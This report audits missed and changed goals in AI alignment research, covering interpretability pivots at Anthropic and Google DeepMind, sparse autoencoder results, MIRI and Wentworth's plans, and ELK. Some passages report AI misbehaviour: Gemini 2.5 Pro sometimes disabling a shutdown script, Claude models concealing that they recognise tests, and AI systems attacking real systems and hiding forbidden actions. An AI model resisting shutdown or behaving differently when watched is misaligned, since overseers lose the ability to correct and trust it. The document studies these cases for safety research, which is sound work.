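Any of these defences can be true. By several accounts, OpenAI's Superalignment team lacked the compute it had been promised. Tetlock was suspicious because experts used the defences selectively. Those whose forecasts had failed often said they had almost been right, but those whose forecasts had succeeded rarely said they had almost been wrong. If near misses were common, both groups should have mentioned them. An auditor can make the same comparison by also asking teams that met their deadlines how close they came to missing them.

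Tetlock also asked some experts in advance how likely an event would be if their own view of a situation was correct, and how likely if a rival view was. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of her view, and says that a coup has a 20% chance if she is right and a 60% chance if her rivals are. If the coup happens, her confidence in her view should fall to 57%. Tetlock found that experts who had been wrong generally changed their minds by much less than they should have, given their own estimates. Research teams could make similar estimates when they set a goal, of how likely they would be to miss the deadline if their approach was sound and if it was not.

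Memory makes this worse. When Tetlock asked experts to recall their earlier forecasts, they tended to remember giving what happened a higher probability than they had. A researcher may sincerely say in an interview that the team always doubted it could finish in two years, but only a document from the time can show whether the team said so.

### Clinical trials that changed their outcomes

Medicine has tried to solve this problem by making researchers write their goals down first. Before a clinical trial starts, its organisers are supposed to register which outcomes they will measure, such as deaths within a year. They may change these later, but under the usual reporting standards they should declare and explain the change. Otherwise they could measure 20 outcomes and report only the three that look best.

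The COMPare project, led by the physician Ben Goldacre, checked how well this works. For about six weeks in late 2015, his team examined every trial published in five leading medical journals and compared the reported outcomes with the ones declared in advance. In 58 of the 67 trials (87%), the team found discrepancies serious enough to write to the journal. On average, the trials correctly reported 76% of their main declared outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and each added 5.4 new outcomes without saying they were new. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters.

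COMPare counted undeclared changes without judging the motives for them, and some of the missing outcomes were minor, so the 87% doesn't mean that 87% of trials hid a failure. The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine*, one of the journals, also objected to the baseline. COMPare used a protocol published before the trial began if it could find one, and otherwise the first registry entry. The editors argued that early registry entries are often vague or out of date, and that COMPare was ignoring legitimate later amendments. In effect, COMPare scored the trials against their original baselines, and the editors wanted it to use the current ones. Scoring against both would have shown how many of the discrepancies depended on that choice.

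Both sides could at least look up what the researchers had first declared. Alignment research has no such registry, so nobody can calculate a comparable figure for it. The medical result suggests that a registry would also need someone to check it, because these were prominent trials in journals that had agreed to uphold the standards.

### Running the audit

Given these findings, the auditor should collect the dated documents and fill in the milestone record and change register before speaking to anyone. The auditor should then interview people in different roles, separately, so that a manager's account doesn't influence a developer's. If someone gives a reason that appears in no document from the time, the auditor can include it but should mark it as remembered.

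The people who classify the changes should not know whether the team met its goal. This is fairly simple for the "harder or easier" field, where the auditor gives the coders the two wordings in random order, without dates or names, and asks which results would pass each. Coders who don't know which wording came first can't favour the answer that makes the team look good or bad. Judging whether a miss was already foreseeable requires dates and progress reports, so someone else should fill in that field. Blinding will sometimes fail, since anyone who follows AI will recognise OpenAI's research intern goal and remember that the company declared it a success. Coders from another field may be best for famous cases, though they will need help with technical terms.

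The auditor should also publish how often the coders agreed. The raw rate can mislead, because two people who guess will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce. For example, two imaginary coders classified nine changes to Anthropic's roadmap. If we ask only whether each change made a goal easier, and count the dropped goal as easier, the first coder says yes once and the second says yes six times. They agree on four of the nine changes, or 44%. Coders who said yes at random at those rates would agree 37% of the time, so kappa is only 0.12.

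The coders can then discuss their disagreements and settle the ones that come from misreading, but the auditor should report the kappa from before the discussion. Otherwise, one persuasive coder could turn a kappa of 0.12 into perfect agreement without making the wording of the goals any clearer.

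## Interpretability goals at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside a neural network. For years, teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind worked towards a complete account of how a network turns its input into an answer. Both have since prioritized more limited, practical goals. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025 and Anthropic's in December 2026, and both explained why. But neither company seems to have published a firm date for completing that account, so it is hard to tell whether anyone's forecast was wrong.

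### Understanding a model or finding its faults

A language model represents what it reads as long lists of numbers called activations. Its developers can look up every number, but they don't know what the numbers mean. In image-recognition models, researchers found single artificial neurons that responded to something recognisable, such as a car or a wheel. Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated concepts, because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons.

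A complete account would identify all these concepts and explain how they combine to produce the model's behaviour. Finding a particular fault requires much less understanding. For example, a tool can flag requests for help with a weapon even if nobody knows how the model finds rhymes.

Figures in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggest that the complete account was still far off. Anthropic had found over 30 million concepts, or "features", in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, in which case the company had found at most about 3% of Sonnet's.

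### What Anthropic aimed for, and by when

In the same essay, published in April 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic and others had spent several years trying to create something like an MRI scanner that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". He said Anthropic had a goal of reaching the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years interpretability would be "a true 'MRI for AI'", dependable enough to find faults even in highly capable systems.

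An auditor should record the goal and the bet separately. A company can aim for 2027 even if its chief executive thinks 2030 is more likely, so missing the goal would be weaker evidence of bad judgement than losing the bet. The bet's deadline falls between April 2030 and April 2035, and its terms are unclear. Amodei forecast a date for the complete account only if "a true MRI" means a scanner that reveals everything, rather than one that diagnoses problems.

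As of 5 December 2026, the 2027 goal is still pending. "By 2027" could mean before 1 January 2027, less than four weeks away, or before the end of 2027. The goal also has no test for whether it has been met. Nobody can tell whether a tool detects "most" problems without knowing how many there are, and some may never be discovered. An easy test would be to find more than half the faults that researchers plant in test models. A harder test would be to list every serious problem that emerges in Claude over a year and check whether interpretability tools had flagged most of them beforehand without too many false alarms. Anthropic could still choose a test before the deadline.

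Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap included a Constitution goal, due on 1 October 2026 and since retired. A narrower aim within it was to use interpretability in a way that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone", meaning that it reveals things that testing a model's behaviour does not. Anthropic had only moderate confidence in this aim, partly because studying a new model's internals might take longer than the release date allowed. Recent system cards include evidence from interpretability, which shows that Anthropic used the methods but not how often they revealed something new.

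### Why Anthropic's team changed its priorities

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that the team had historically focused on a long-term agenda aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models". Over the previous year, it had moved towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within "6 to 18 months". It had also begun to describe what models are thinking at other levels of detail, without breaking everything down into components. The reasons for these changes fall into three groups.

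| Reason | What Lindsey reports | Type of cause |
|---|---|---|
| The original aim is difficult | A complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to achieve | Difficulty that became clear during the work |
| Misbehaving models have created new needs | AI systems have attacked real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, while their written reasoning may be getting less informative | Changed priorities |
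| Other tools work better | Researchers are making progress at translating internal activity into text | Changed method |

The new needs justify a change of direction only because the complete account was still far off. If it had been nearly finished, misbehaving models would have been a reason to finish it quickly, since it would have been an excellent tool for investigating them.

The team was not necessarily behind schedule. If it had always expected to need until the mid-2030s, urgent problems in 2026 could have justified the switch even while work was going to plan. Without a date for the original aim, an outsider can't tell whether the team had fallen behind.

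Some of the team's new work is also closer to the 2027 goal than the rest. Amodei's goal was to detect problems, and the team is working on monitors that catch misbehaviour as it happens. Investigating why Claude attacked a real system is valuable, but it explains a problem that someone has already detected.

### Turning internal activity into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the new tools, the natural language autoencoder, which the researchers built from two copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Researchers train the two together, rewarding accurate rebuilding. Leaving something important out of a description makes the activation harder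 to rebuild, so training favors descriptions that include it. In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative during training.

Nothing in this training directly rewards a description for being true or even readable. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with other methods.

They used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where Claude believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. An auditor who read only the model's answers and written reasoning could easily have missed this. The finding is good evidence that interpretability can add something to behavioural tests, which was the roadmap's aim.

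The researchers also gave the tool to AI agents that had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with other methods, and could succeed even without the misaligned model's training data. Success without the data is important because an earlier exercise of this kind had turned out to be easier than it looked. Sam Marks, one of the paper's authors, had acknowledged in an online discussion that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning was a good alternative to interpretability in that exercise, and an investigator without the data can't do such a search.

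Because researchers planted the fault in this benchmark, it resembles the easy test of the 2027 goal more than the demanding one. Lindsey says Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activity into text, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes natural language autoencoders because the copy of the model that writes descriptions can make up thoughts the model never had, and because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given explanation. These faults would be serious in a monitor that decided by itself whether to stop a model, but they matter less if investigators treat each description as a lead and look for other evidence.

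### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's team announced its change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team wrote that it had moved from "the ambitious goal of complete reverse-engineering of neural networks" to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The researchers now start from a problem that matters for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, choose a task on today's models that stands in for that problem, and test whether they can do the task. They try the simplest methods first and develop new ones only if those fail.

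The team sometimes studies a model without looking inside it. In one experiment, the researchers told Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that it would be shut down before it finished a set of maths problems, and the model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. They read its written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they made clear in the prompt that shutting down took priority, the model always complied.

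Their main example of useful work with a model's internals came from Lindsey's team at Anthropic. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but mainly because the model had become good at recognising tests. Lindsey's team found a pattern in the model's activations associated with being tested, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. The team had found the pattern by comparing just two prompts and had only a rough idea of what was happening in the model.

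DeepMind's reasons resemble Anthropic's. The team was "disappointed by the amount of progress made by ambitious mech interp work", both its own and others'. ("Mech interp" is short for mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's mechanisms.) The team listed several obstacles to a complete account. For example, when researchers disable part of a network to see what it does, other parts can compensate and hide the effect. AI agents that use tools over many steps are also much harder to explain than a model that gives a single answer. By then, models had begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising when they are being tested. The team particularly valued work that would be useful within two to five years, in case AGI arrives that soon.

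### The results with sparse autoencoders

Much of the team's disappointment came from sparse autoencoders, which it had spent much of 2024 studying. A sparse autoencoder represents a model's activations using a few features from a very large dictionary, then approximately reconstructs the activations from those features. Researchers hoped each feature would match one concept in the model.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, tested whether these features helped with a practical task, recognising harmful requests to a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 model. They disguised some requests with jailbreaks and trained classifiers to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They tested the classifiers on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks absent from training. They expected a classifier based on a few clear concepts to handle unfamiliar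 jailbreaks better, because it would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

The comparison was with a linear probe, a much simpler tool that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. The score is the proportion of harmful-harmless request pairs in which the classifier ranks the harmful request higher. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Classifier | Familiar kinds of request | Unfamiliar kinds of request |
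|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the original activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One feature from a sparse autoencoder | Could not fit even the training examples | Worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 features | Performed well | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the rebuilt activations | Lost 0.0018 | Lost 0.048 |
| The same, after extra training of the autoencoder on chats | Lost 0.0024 | Lost 0.039 |

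The losses in the last two rows are relative to the probe on the original activations. If they use the same scale, a loss of 0.048 means that the probe ranks about 5% of the unfamiliar pairs wrongly instead of almost none. The autoencoder had lost information that hardly mattered for familiar requests but mattered for new ones. The extra training closed only about half the gap between the linear probe and classifiers that used the features themselves.

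Sparse autoencoders did help the researchers notice that only the harmless set of training requests contained questions, because a feature for question marks separated the two sets very well. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences, which probably helped the linear probe too and made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoders. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could reveal such patterns about as well.

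Marks argued that even if sparse autoencoders listed a model's concepts perfectly, classifiers based on a few of those concepts might not handle unfamiliar requests much better than an ordinary linear probe. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether sparse autoencoders find the right ones. This is a good reason not to treat this one experiment as decisive. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision rested on several failed applications, many technical flaws and a lack of convincing successes.

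*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides more direct evidence, from artificial data in which the researchers knew the true features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, even though they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Researchers had often judged progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt activations, but these results show that an autoencoder can score well on this measure while missing most of the features. Nanda and colleagues made a similar criticism of their own work, writing that relying on such measures had been a significant tactical error and that they would have progressed much faster by testing the tools on practical tasks.

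### The case for the ambitious aim

The strongest reason to keep working towards a complete account of a model is that detectors usually find only what someone thought to look for. A team can train a probe to recognise harmful requests because it has examples of them, but it has none for a problem nobody has imagined. Marks suggested that many people had been excited about sparse autoencoders as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on an exhaustive and highly accurate account.

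In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one researcher also objected to choosing work by its expected effects, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone planned for benefits within ten years. The commenter feared that the next generation of safety researchers would abandon fundamental understanding before they knew what they were giving up. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that practical tests favour whatever beats the simplest alternative, which may not be what produces understanding.

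DeepMind's team recognises part of that danger. Its example is a lie detector that catches only models that explicitly think "I should lie now". Such a detector could do very well on a benchmark but fail against a model that deceives strategically. The team proposes to keep checking whether the task still represents the real problem. It also thinks long-term projects generally break down into smaller steps that researchers can test as they go. Marks went further and doubted that an exhaustive account would be worth much more than a rough one.

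Neither side can settle this from the results so far. The failures of sparse autoencoders are evidence against one route to a complete account. DeepMind's team says it can't rule out that more ambitious goals would succeed with more time and investment, and it still wants some people to pursue them. The example of Newton and Darwin is less helpful for deciding how many people should, because it leaves out the curious people who spent their careers on ideas that led nowhere. The example also implies that fundamental research can't have useful deadlines, and without them no audit could show whether the research was late.

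### Scoring the two agendas

| Goal | Date | Score as of 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's original aim: a complete account | None, unless Amodei's bet covers it | Not reached, but not late |
| Anthropic's 2025 goal: detect most model problems | 2027 | Pending |
| Anthropic's revised aim: help safety work now or within 6 to 18 months | June 2027 to June 2028 for the later work, counted from the update | Some tools already in use; the rest pending |
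| DeepMind's original aim: complete reverse-engineering | None | Not reached, but not late |
| DeepMind's revised aim: progress on problems that matter for AGI | None for the programme as a whole | Cannot be audited as a whole, though individual tasks can |

Both teams changed their goals. Nanda and colleagues say their new approach is no longer mechanistic interpretability. In a change register, the auditor should mark both goals as "different" rather than "easier", because a complete account that arrived in 2035 would meet only the old goals, while an imperfect monitor that caught real misbehaviour in 2027 would meet only the new ones.

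There is also some evidence of optimism, mostly from DeepMind. The team's disappointment implies that it had expected more, and its prediction that classifiers based on a few features would work better on unfamiliar requests mostly proved false. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda for a podcast, reports that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious vision he once had for the field is "probably dead". But misjudging whether a method works is different from misjudging how long a project will take, and DeepMind's disappointment can't be converted into months of estimating error because the team gave no date for the complete account.

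The evidence of optimism is weaker for Anthropic. Lindsey reports that the original aim was difficult, but the team may have expected that. Amodei wrote in 2025 that the field seemed "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way", but his bet still has at least three years left, and it was about the field's trajectory at the time, which has since changed.

Another commenter on DeepMind's announcement called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and pointed to criticisms of mechanistic interpretability that they had published years earlier. Anyone who looked could therefore have found doubts, which is relevant to whether the difficulty was really a discovery. The criticisms would be stronger evidence if the commenter had predicted which methods would fail and by when, because many research programmes have early critics, including some that succeed.

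Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not reach their similar conclusions independently. Both teams had worked on sparse autoencoders, and DeepMind's main example of the new approach came from Anthropic. If sparse autoencoders were a poor way to reach a complete account, both teams would have been disappointed for the same reason. Their changes of direction are therefore weaker evidence that a complete account is out of reach than two independent changes would be.

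## Theoretical alignment programmes and the dispute over the original problem

Some researchers think nobody can reliably align very powerful AI systems without a better understanding of what agents, goals and concepts are. They work mainly on definitions and proofs, which are even harder to schedule than experiments, and most of their programmes have published no deadlines. But John Wentworth, an independent researcher, published a plan with dates and probabilities in 2021 and has reviewed it every year since.

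### MIRI's two agendas

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, turned to alignment around 2003. In 2014 it published a technical agenda that listed open problems in what it later called agent foundations and set no deadlines for solving them. MIRI hoped to work out mathematically how a reliable agent would reason and make decisions before anyone built a dangerously capable one.

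In 2017 MIRI shifted its main focus to new research directions, including a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization". It hoped to build AI that would be easier to align than systems trained by the usual methods. MIRI kept most of this work private. In December 2019 it reported "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results. A year later, *2020 Updates and Strategy* (Bourgon, 2020) quoted MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, as saying the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed".

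MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported "less concrete progress than we expected", so MIRI had been too optimistic. But it had never published how much progress it expected or by when, and outsiders therefore can't tell how far short it fell. Soares was unsure why the project had failed, and named the team's execution, the difficulty of the subject, and flaws in the underlying theory as possible causes. Poor execution would be an estimating error, unexpected difficulty would be discovered work, and a flawed theory would mean that no amount of extra time would have been enough.

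Soares also said that the work was too slow given how far off he thought AGI might be. A project that needs 20 years would finish in time if AGI were 30 years away but not if it were 10 years away, even if the researchers worked at the same pace. MIRI may have lost hope partly because it came to expect AGI sooner, but Soares didn't say whether his estimate had changed.

MIRI's budget is much easier to audit than its private research. MIRI had forecast spending $6.4 million to $7.4 million in 2020, most likely $6.8 million. In December, Bourgon expected the total to be slightly above $7.4 million, mainly because of the cost of relocating staff and taking precautions during the pandemic. MIRI could have made similar forecasts about its private research and given them to an outside reviewer to open later.

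The 2020 announcement concerned the research directions that MIRI started in 2017, so it doesn't show that the 2014 agenda failed. Agent foundations research continued alongside those directions. MIRI later published a list of its changes of focus, which an auditor can use for the dates and rough descriptions in a change register. In 2024 it made policy and public communication its main priorities. The 2014 agenda is therefore unfinished, but it had no deadline to miss.

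### Wentworth's yearly forecasts

The two main steps in *The Plan* (Wentworth, 2021) are to clear up researchers' confusion about what agents are, and then to build an AI that correctly learns human values and acts on them. Wentworth gave this a better than even chance of working in time, although his median estimate for the arrival of AGI was 10 to 15 years.

Most of his research is about natural abstraction, the idea that different minds in the same environment tend to form the same concepts. His standard example is a gas in a box. Each collision magnifies any uncertainty about the molecules' positions and speeds, so after a short time the only useful facts left are the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume. A human and a superintelligence would both have to describe the gas in those terms. If human concepts are also shared in this way, researchers might find them inside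 an AI system and use them to set its goals.

| Forecast | First published | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions, ready to demonstrate | 2021 | First half of 2022 | Missed |
| A shared paradigm for the field, or at least a workable one of his own | 2021 | About December 2026 | By the end of 2024 he had largely given up on the shared one |
| Better than even odds that the plan works in time | 2021 | Before AGI | Pending, but he put the odds of a good outcome below 50% in 2024 |
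| Core concepts in about three years, then about five years to make them work in practice | 2022, as a private estimate from 2021 | End of 2024 and end of 2029 | Core concepts still incomplete at the end of 2025 |
| 40% chance that the field converges on decoding the internal language of neural networks | 2022 | Between late 2023 and late 2024 | Apparently not, judging by his complaints in 2024 |

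Wentworth reported in *The Plan* (2022) that the algorithms due that year "basically didn't happen". He spent less time on research than he expected because he said yes to almost every conference and workshop in the first half of the year and also trained new researchers. He and a colleague also tried and failed to calculate abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells on a grid. Because his priorities changed and an attempt also failed, nobody can tell whether working full time on research would have been enough to produce the algorithms.

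In the same update, Wentworth reconsidered what goal to give the first superhuman AI systems. His main long-term target was still an AI that learns human values, but he now also considered other targets for early systems, such as corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it. He wrote that this change had not affected his daily work, since he needed to understand abstraction whichever target he chose. By his account, then, the change does not explain the missed algorithms.

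Wentworth's standard for success has also risen. In 2022 he wrote that an experiment on an image-generating network had worked "quite well". In *The Plan* (2024) he described spending three to four months with his colleague David Lorell on an image editor that "did not work very well". When a reader asked about the earlier experiment, Wentworth replied that the two projects had been about equally successful. In the earlier one, which used a small network trained on handwritten digits, he had been content to move anything in the image in a natural way. He wanted the editor to make changes such as moving one person's head. Comparing only the two verdicts would suggest that the research had become less successful.

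He had expected the editor to fail, since he and Lorell were deliberately trying the easiest approach at every step, but he wrongly expected the failure to give them useful feedback. He now considers the project "a pretty major mistake" because they learned so little from it.

Much of Wentworth's original optimism depended on other people. He expected engineers to apply his algorithms, and the whole field to speed up once it agreed on which questions to ask. By the end of 2024 he had largely stopped expecting the field to speed up, and he and Lorell estimated that they would need to become three to four times as productive to be roughly on track. The absence of outside help counts as a forecasting error rather than a case of missing resources, because nobody had promised him that help and expecting it was part of his forecast.

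The 40% forecast was more cautious, and earns a fairly good Brier score of 0.16 even if it failed.

The theory itself offers better evidence of an estimating error. Wentworth had privately estimated that the core concepts would be ready at the end of 2024. A year after that date, he wrote in *The Plan* (Wentworth, 2025) that the mathematical framework he and Lorell had developed was arguably the only rigorous foothold on the core problem so far, and that they didn't yet know what the next one would look like. The theory had therefore overrun a three-year estimate by at least a year, or a third. This figure is rough, because he had expected theory and practice to overlap and had lost research time in 2022. It also depends on his memory, because he first published the estimate a year after making it. One reader, who had not followed the work in detail since mid-2024, told him that he didn't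 seem to be making much progress relative to how close he had said he was.

Wentworth's plan has become harder to audit. In *The Plan* (2023), he added a medium-term goal, a "grand theorem" about how structures inside a trained system come to match natural concepts in its environment, but gave no date for it. He also explained that he works on obstacles shared by many possible plans rather than trying to carry out a particular one. This is sensible when the right approach is unknown, but it means he can replace the plan without changing what he works on, so a new plan is little evidence of whether the old one was failing.

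He said in advance that if AGI seemed only 18 to 24 months away, he would stop most of the theoretical work and put together the best solution he could. An auditor should treat that switch, if he makes it, as part of the original plan.

### Eliciting latent knowledge and Safeguarded AI

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by Paul Christiano, published a problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) in December 2021. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief could tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. The AI might know that the diamond is gone, and the problem is to train it to say so. This is difficult because the people who mark its answers during training also rely on the camera. An AI that reports what a person watching the screen would believe gets the same marks as one that reports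 the truth.

ARC posed this as an open problem with no deadline, but it had a kind of acceptance test. A solution had to work even in the worst case, so anyone could refute a proposal by describing a plausible situation in which it would fail. This makes it quick to reject a proposal but hard to show that one has succeeded, because someone might find a counterexample later.

ARC then turned to mathematical explanations of why a network behaves as it does. If researchers could explain the AI's normal predictions, they might notice when it predicts a picture of the diamond for an unusual reason, such as tampering. Christiano presented this as a possible way to solve ELK, so an auditor should record it as a new method for the same goal. Neither method had a target date, so an auditor can't tell from the change whether ARC was behind schedule.

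When the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began its Safeguarded AI programme, it stated in writing that it wanted to combine mathematical models of the world with proofs, to give quantitative guarantees that an AI system would behave safely in a particular setting. ARIA originally placed the programme under the heading "Mathematics for Safe AI", but its *Funded projects* now lists it under "Trust Everything, Everywhere", next to a programme called Scaling Trust. The programme's teams still include experts in category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, and in formal verification, which means proving that a system meets a specification.

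The auditor should record a new heading in the change register, but it doesn't show that the goal changed. To check that, the auditor has to compare the dated objectives, especially which systems the guarantees must cover and how strong the guarantees must be. A guarantee for a simulated power grid would be much easier to achieve than one for a real grid, but both would fit under either heading.

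### Do researchers drift towards easier problems?

*The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) argues that the shared paradigm never developed because most alignment researchers have ended up working on problems where they can make progress, whether or not solving them would help people survive. In this report's terms, the field has replaced the scope of its original problem with an easier one.

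One of his explanations is selection. He imagines a newcomer who spends a few months on ELK, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance work. Another newcomer studies debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge the answer. This second newcomer gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him.

Uneven departures could change a field even if nobody who stays changes goals. Suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easier ones, and two years later 10 of the first group and 35 of the second remain. The share working on hard problems has fallen from 50% to 22%, but the change registers of the remaining 45 researchers would all be empty.

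Wentworth's other explanation is that researchers flinch from hard problems. Someone working on ELK begins to wonder how to manage without trustworthy sensors, sees no way to start, and turns back to an easier question within seconds. They justify the switch afterwards, perhaps by saying that the easier version is a useful first step, or that it will help with near-term AI, which can then solve the rest.

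He doesn't try to prove the drift has happened, and refers readers who doubt it to other essays. He says a researcher who flinches will always find another justification if someone refutes the first. Asking researchers for their reasons therefore can't test his claim, but observing how they behave could.

| Evidence to collect | Result that would support Wentworth | Result that would count against him |
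|---|---|---|
| Newcomers' first problems, rated for difficulty and importance before the outcomes are known | People on hard problems leave or lose funding more often, even when the problems are equally important | Both groups leave at similar rates |
| Dated notes from people who switch problems | They switch before making a serious attempt | They switch after recorded attempts that failed for clear reasons |
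| Later uses of results from easier problems | The results rarely help with the harder ones | Researchers on the harder problems often build on them |

The last row matters most, because Wentworth admits that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. One reviewer of the essay argued that much of what Wentworth complains about is researchers correctly prioritising tractable problems. The reviewer also said Wentworth got some checkable facts wrong, such as the technical background of participants in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Another reviewer found the essay insightful but thought that people can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without trying to solve the whole problem directly.

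Wentworth also has a stake in the answer. His 2021 forecast relied on the field, and the essay attributes the forecast's failure largely to other researchers, much as the software managers blamed events outside their control. That is a reason to want the data, but hardly to dismiss him, since he has also been unusually open about his own mistakes.

### What did MIRI say was hard?

In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which could answer everyday ethical questions sensibly and usually did what people meant. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this should make MIRI's writers more optimistic, because they had said these abilities would be hard to achieve. MIRI's writers believed the main difficulty had always been getting an AI to act on human values. Each side thought the other had misdescribed the original problem.

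Much of the confusion comes from three different tasks.

| Task | What success would mean | Barnett | MIRI's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The AI can predict what people value | MIRI never thought this would be hard for a superintelligence | Agree |
| Specification | People have a usable way to rate outcomes by human values | MIRI said it was hard, and GPT-4 can nearly do it as well as an ordinary person | GPT-4's answers don't solve a major part of the problem |
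| Pursuit | A powerful AI reliably acts on those ratings | Still unsolved | The main difficulty |

The dispute is mostly about the middle row. Barnett collected passages from MIRI's earlier writing, and several of them support both sides.

| Text | For Barnett's reading | For MIRI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rob Bensinger's essay on a genie that "knows but doesn't care" | Programmers must write the AI's goal while they still understand human values imperfectly | A superintelligence could fully understand human values without adopting them |
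| Soares's 2016 paper on value learning | Safely extracting preferences from a model of a person would be "no easy task" | "Safely" could require more than sensible answers |
| Soares's 2017 talk, which used the story of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom | The "first difficulty" is that Mickey left things he cares about out of the broom's goal | The critical work includes connecting the goal correctly to the part of the system that pursues it |
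| MIRI's technical agenda, 2017 edition | Writing out people's full intentions for a machine is "implausible if not impossible" | A system that can work out the intended goals must still be built to pursue them |

The 2017 edition of the agenda cites work published that year, so an auditor who wants the original baseline would need to check the wording against the 2014 edition. Judging by the 2017 wording, MIRI had clearly separated understanding a goal from pursuing it years before GPT-4, so it did not invent the distinction to explain away GPT-4. A 2019 fundraising post, in which MIRI described its goal as learning to reliably "aim" future AI systems "at known goals", is also consistent with its later position.

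Barnett is also right that MIRI presented specification as a serious problem of its own. A listener to the 2017 talk could reasonably have concluded that choosing the right goal was a large part of the work. But the agenda called it implausible to write out human intentions by hand, and suggested that a system could learn them from examples, as it learns to recognise cats. Language models have done roughly that. Their success is progress on a problem the agenda listed as unsolved, but it doesn't contradict the agenda.

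Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied that Barnett had missed a step in the argument. Yudkowsky argued that the complexity of human wishes matters because it makes them hard to build into an AI's preferences, even if the AI can predict them perfectly. One commenter suggested that the instruction could now be very short: ask GPT what is good. Barnett accepted this as a fair summary of his side. A critic responded that "phone a random person and ask" is just as short and wouldn't solve alignment. Others thought this analogy unfair, because a person on the phone would be slower than the AI and know less about the decision, while a language model could be part of the AI's own thinking. None of this shows that a powerful AI would keep following the model's answers, and Barnett doesn't claim that it would.

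The two sides also seem to apply different tests for whether specification has been solved. The easier test requires a system to judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, which GPT-4 could nearly do according to Barnett. The harder test requires ratings that stay safe when a superintelligence searches for the outcome with the highest score, since such a search could find strange outcomes that a person would rate highly by mistake. Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to require better than human judgement, and cites an essay in which Yudkowsky treats the judgements to be captured as ones already in an ordinary person's brain. A definition of the problem on Arbital, a website that hosted MIRI's explanations, supports the harder test by giving the target as "our true intended notion of value V in all its glory". Neither passage specifies how well a system must do to pass, so the original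 specification goal has to be scored "cannot be audited".

The record contains one clear forecasting error. A colleague of Yudkowsky's, whom Barnett quotes, acknowledged that neither of them had expected AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. They were wrong about the order in which abilities would arrive. Whether they were also wrong about the difficulty of alignment depends on how much early language ability helps, which the two sides dispute.

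MIRI's emphasis may have moved from specification to pursuit, but these passages can't establish that. Barnett chose them to support an argument, and a speaker may open a talk with the broom example because it is easy to explain, not because it shows the hardest part of the problem. A fairer test would be to take all of MIRI's technical writing before 2020, remove the dates, and have coders record how much of it concerns each task. Even that would measure how much attention MIRI gave each task, not how difficult it expected each to be. It would have helped if MIRI had estimated in 2014, as Tetlock asked his experts to do, how much its view would change if machines learned to answer moral questions sensibly long before they became dangerous.

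## Changes to AI companies' safety policies

A company's safety commitment can have a deadline without naming a date, unlike MIRI's undated research agenda. The company promises to have a safeguard ready before its models can do something dangerous, so the deadline arrives when a model gains that ability. The company usually decides when that has happened.

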